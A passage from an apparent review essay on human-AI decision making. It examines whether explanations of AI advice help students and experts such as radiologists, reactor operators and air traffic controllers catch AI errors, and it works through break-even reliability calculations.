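| Answer and reasons written by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

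Students who saw only the AI's answer would have done better by copying it every time. Those who also saw its reasons did better than the AI, which few groups in this field have done. They accepted more correct advice and caught more of the AI's errors, but still missed over half.

The verification account offers an explanation. A student can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture before checking it. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar. They also point out that they changed the model along with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasons for the puzzles, and for some puzzles the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were. ChatGPT-5 wrote the reasons for the logic questions, so those reasons may have been better. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would need reasons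 of similar quality for both.

Even if the task is the cause, the result wouldn't carry over directly to radiology. A written rationale for an X-ray seems more like the puzzles because it also describes a picture in words. But radiologists write and read such descriptions every day, so they may find it much easier than students do to translate between pictures and words.

### Who can stand in for an expert

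Licensed reactor operators are scarce, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied whether students can replace them in experiments. In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) compared 71 students with 18 operators on the same kind of touchscreen simulator. Another 30 operators used a conventional control panel. For the touchscreen studies, the researchers simplified the control room and the procedures so students could manage them. Students and operators on the touchscreens did not differ significantly in overall workload ratings or in heart and brain measurements. Lin and colleagues conclude that trained novices can serve as models of expert operators.

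The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. With groups of 71 and 18, the comparison had a good chance (about 80%) of detecting only a fairly large difference:

2.8 × √(1/71 + 1/18) ≈ 0.74 standard deviations

On a more detailed questionnaire, the operators with touchscreens reported lower demands on three scales. More importantly, the study compared workload and did not test how people respond to AI advice. Even if a student and an operator found a procedure equally tiring, the operator might be the only one to notice a wrong step.

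Students can still reveal problems with the equipment. *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations* (Dickerson and Hughes Green, 2025), a reanalysis of data from the same research programme, found that both students and operators needed repeated attempts to work the touchscreen controls, especially those near the top and bottom. The similarity isn't surprising, since reaching a control takes no knowledge of reactors. Both groups also rated their workload lower than the physiological measurements suggested.

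Studies of students can also show how people use explained advice on a task they have learned from scratch. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the screen also showed how the software had calculated its scores. If the software had not accounted for rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph.

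This display gave students what they needed to find the software's errors, but they didn't reject significantly more wrong advice. They accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. Overall, they became better at telling correct advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the software.

About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. Seeing the confidence level had no overall benefit. When the software was less confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

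Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to accept wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. The difference could come from the accuracy of the low-confidence advice rather than the pilots' expertise. The pilots' software was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. With two options, a pilot who always rejected such advice would be right 75% of the time, while a student who always rejected the less confident advice would be right only 40% of the time. This rule would have helped the pilots and harmed the students, whatever either group knew about the task.

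Tatasciore and colleagues add that studies of experts in more realistic settings have generally found benefits from transparency too. The third reactor experiment at Halden was an exception, and the experts in these studies were often supervising automation rather than answering one proposal at a time. Recruiting online workers raises similar doubts, since the 2026 meta-analysis found that they gained less from AI.

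Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried replacing human participants with AI. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65 overall and 0.67 in the study of reliance.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the ranking covered only three conditions. Swapping two adjacent conditions still leaves a correlation of 0.5, and a random order scores 0.5 or more half the time. All 14 models reached 0.5, which is unlikely to be luck, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes. The researchers also left a second reliance task out of their main results because the models were already so accurate without help that explanations could improve their answers very little. This problem will get worse as models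 improve.

The people in that reliance study were not experts. Only one of the five studies used professionals, 70 healthcare workers who used explanations to help correct an AI's training data. In that study, the average correlation was 0.57, and two recent Claude models got two of the three comparisons between explanations wrong. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models alongside tests with people. A hospital could reasonably use the models to discard a confusing display before asking radiologists to spend time on it, but not to decide whether a display is safe.

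### When the AI is more or less reliable

Suppose the expert from the first worked example moves to a hospital where the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases instead of 80. If she accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice at the same rates as before, the results are

no explanation: 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4 = 70

explanation A: 60 × 0.975 + 40 × 0.25 = 68.5

explanation B: 60 × 0.875 + 40 × 0.7 = 80.5

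Explanation A now costs her 1.5 correct decisions, although it gained her three at the first hospital. Explanation B, which had added four, adds 10.5. With a very reliable AI, the order changes again:

| Correct decisions of 100 | AI right in 60 | AI right in 80 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 80 | 87.5 |
| Explanation A | 68.5 | 83 | 93.9 |
| Explanation B | 80.5 | 84 | 86.6 |

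An explanation like A raises the acceptance of correct advice by some amount, a, and lowers the rejection of wrong advice by another amount, b. The gain and the loss balance when a·r = b·(1 − r), which gives

break-even reliability = b / (a + b)

The break-even point for explanation A is 0.15 / (0.075 + 0.15), or two thirds. Unlike A, explanation B helps below its break-even point, about 92%, and does harm above it.

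The same calculation works for real results. In the tutoring experiment, written reasons made tutors 5 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice and 9 points less likely to reject wrong advice. The break-even reliability is 9/14, or 64%, so the reasons would have made tutors slightly less accurate with an AI that was right 60% of the time. For the radiologists who looked for lung lesions, the corresponding changes with heatmaps were 9.7 and 6.9 points, so heatmaps would have raised the share of correct decisions with any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time. Both break-even figures are rough because the underlying changes are uncertain.

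If accepting a wrong diagnosis does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the formula becomes

break-even reliability = k·b / (a + k·b)

With k = 5, explanation A needs an AI that is right 91% of the time. Two hospitals with the same software and equally skilled doctors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about an explanation because they use it for different diseases.

These calculations assume that the expert's habits stay the same, but those habits may change. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants knew how reliable the advice was. A more transparent display helped them reject more of the errors when the advice was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable, perhaps because they then didn't examine the display closely enough. A hospital that measured the benefit of an explanation with an early version of its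 software might find that the benefit disappears as the software improves.

Reliability can also fall without anyone telling the users. Researchers usually test an AI on cases similar to those in its training data, and *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) argues that this can make the AI look better than it will be in use. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could push the AI's reliability below the break-even point while its users still trust it as much as before.

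### When the AI outperforms the expert

Most experiments on explanations assume that experts can catch enough of the AI's errors to make checking worthwhile. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system for which this assumption is doubtful. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. However, the physicians were generalists, and Park (2026), in a Korean news report on the system, cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult.

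Suppose that one of these physicians disagrees with the system about a very hard case, and that one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chances are

system right, physician wrong: 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53

physician right, system wrong: 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.06

The system would be right in about nine of ten such disagreements. If a physician rejected just one in 20 of its correct diagnoses, she would have to correct about a quarter of its wrong ones to do as well as the system alone. An explanation that makes her generally more sceptical would probably do harm.

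She may still have information the system lacks, as the hotline staff did when they had spoken to a family. A system that is wrong in 17% of cases will also harm many patients if nobody catches its errors. But the stronger the AI becomes, the more an explanation must offer beyond helping her decide when to overrule it.

Concepts found inside an AI could help experts learn. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts in the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn and that did not appear in human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts. As an explanation, they were shown some of the lines of play that AlphaZero had considered. All four performed better afterwards than at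 the start.

Some of this improvement could come from practice, and there were only four players. But they had almost nothing left to learn from ordinary teaching, so the result suggests that explanations can help experts as well as beginners. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that explanations can also improve the skills of other people if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. A radiologist could study such explanations after her shift, much as some controllers wanted to use detailed displays in debriefings.

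Explanations may also serve accountability. A doctor who follows a stronger system still has to tell the patient why, and an investigator may later need to find out what went wrong. The investigator needs an explanation that accurately describes how the AI reached its output, while a radiologist who wants to learn needs one that is true of lungs. A study that finds an explanation useful for teaching or for accountability therefore provides little evidence about whether it serves the other purpose or helps users catch errors during a shift.

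### What has to match

Before relying on a result from another field, an organisation should compare six conditions:

- Ease of checking: can users confirm or refute the advice with the explanation faster than they could solve the case themselves? Fok and Weld found that this closely tracked success across earlier studies, and the logic questions fit the pattern.
- Time pressure: how long do users have, and what else are they watching? The students with the uncrewed vehicles had up to 25 seconds per mission and no other task. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that confidence information might help more when people are too busy to check the advice themselves.
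- Feedback: do users find out whether the advice was right? Those students did after every mission, but the fraud analysts in the field experiment did not.
- Reliability: is the AI above or below the break-even point, and do users know how often it is right?
- Cost of each error: how much worse is it to accept wrong advice than to reject correct advice?
- User training: do users know the field, and have they learned what the explanation can and can't show? The students practised on 20 missions and watched a presentation about the display before using it.

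No experiment has tested this list as a whole. The list also leaves out differences between the studies. For example, in *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note that experiments differ in whether people decide before they see the advice and in how researchers measure trust.

### From chest X-rays to air traffic

Suppose an air traffic control provider reads that heatmaps improved radiologists' balanced accuracy in the lung lesion experiment. It is considering a display that marks which aircraft most influenced a route proposed by software. The radiology result may not carry over, even though both displays show professionals what the AI used.

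| Condition | Radiologists with heatmaps | Controllers with marked aircraft | Evidence about controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | They still have to identify the shadow | They can compare distances with the legal minimum, but the software may have overlooked an unmarked aircraft | Partly tested: controllers found faults with such a display while watching simulated traffic |
| Time pressure | One image at a time | Many moving aircraft and a deadline for each instruction | Inferred: the watching controllers had no traffic to direct |
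| Feedback | The true diagnosis may take weeks | They soon see whether aircraft stay apart, but not how rejected advice would have worked out | Inferred |
| Reliability | Right on about 45 of 50 images | Unknown until someone tests the software | Untested |
| Cost of errors | Extra tests or a missed lesion | A detour or two aircraft too close together | Inferred |
| User training | Years of reading images | Years of solving conflicts, often with a preferred distance | Partly tested: controllers with different preferred distances changed the advice more |

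Since the heatmaps didn't help radiologists overrule errors, marking the aircraft might at best save some needless detours. If the display also made controllers miss a few more errors, the harm could easily outweigh that benefit. If controllers rejected correct advice 9.7 points less often and accepted wrong advice 6.9 points more often, as the radiologists did, and an accepted error were 100 times as harmful as a needless rejection, the software would have to be right more than 98.6% of the time for the display to do more good than harm.

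The controllers might do better than this, because they can measure the distance between two aircraft. That makes the display more like the factory heatmaps, which did help workers overrule wrong advice. The factory may therefore be the better comparison, even though a controller's job seems closer to a doctor's. But unlike a worker inspecting a circuit board, a controller may also have to watch 20 other aircraft moving towards one another.

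The provider could test this in a simulator by giving controllers the same proposals with and without the aircraft markings, in otherwise normal traffic. Some proposals should be wrong, including a few that create a conflict with an aircraft the software did not mark. The researchers would then record how often controllers accept each kind of error, how often they reject good advice, and what they miss elsewhere in the sector.
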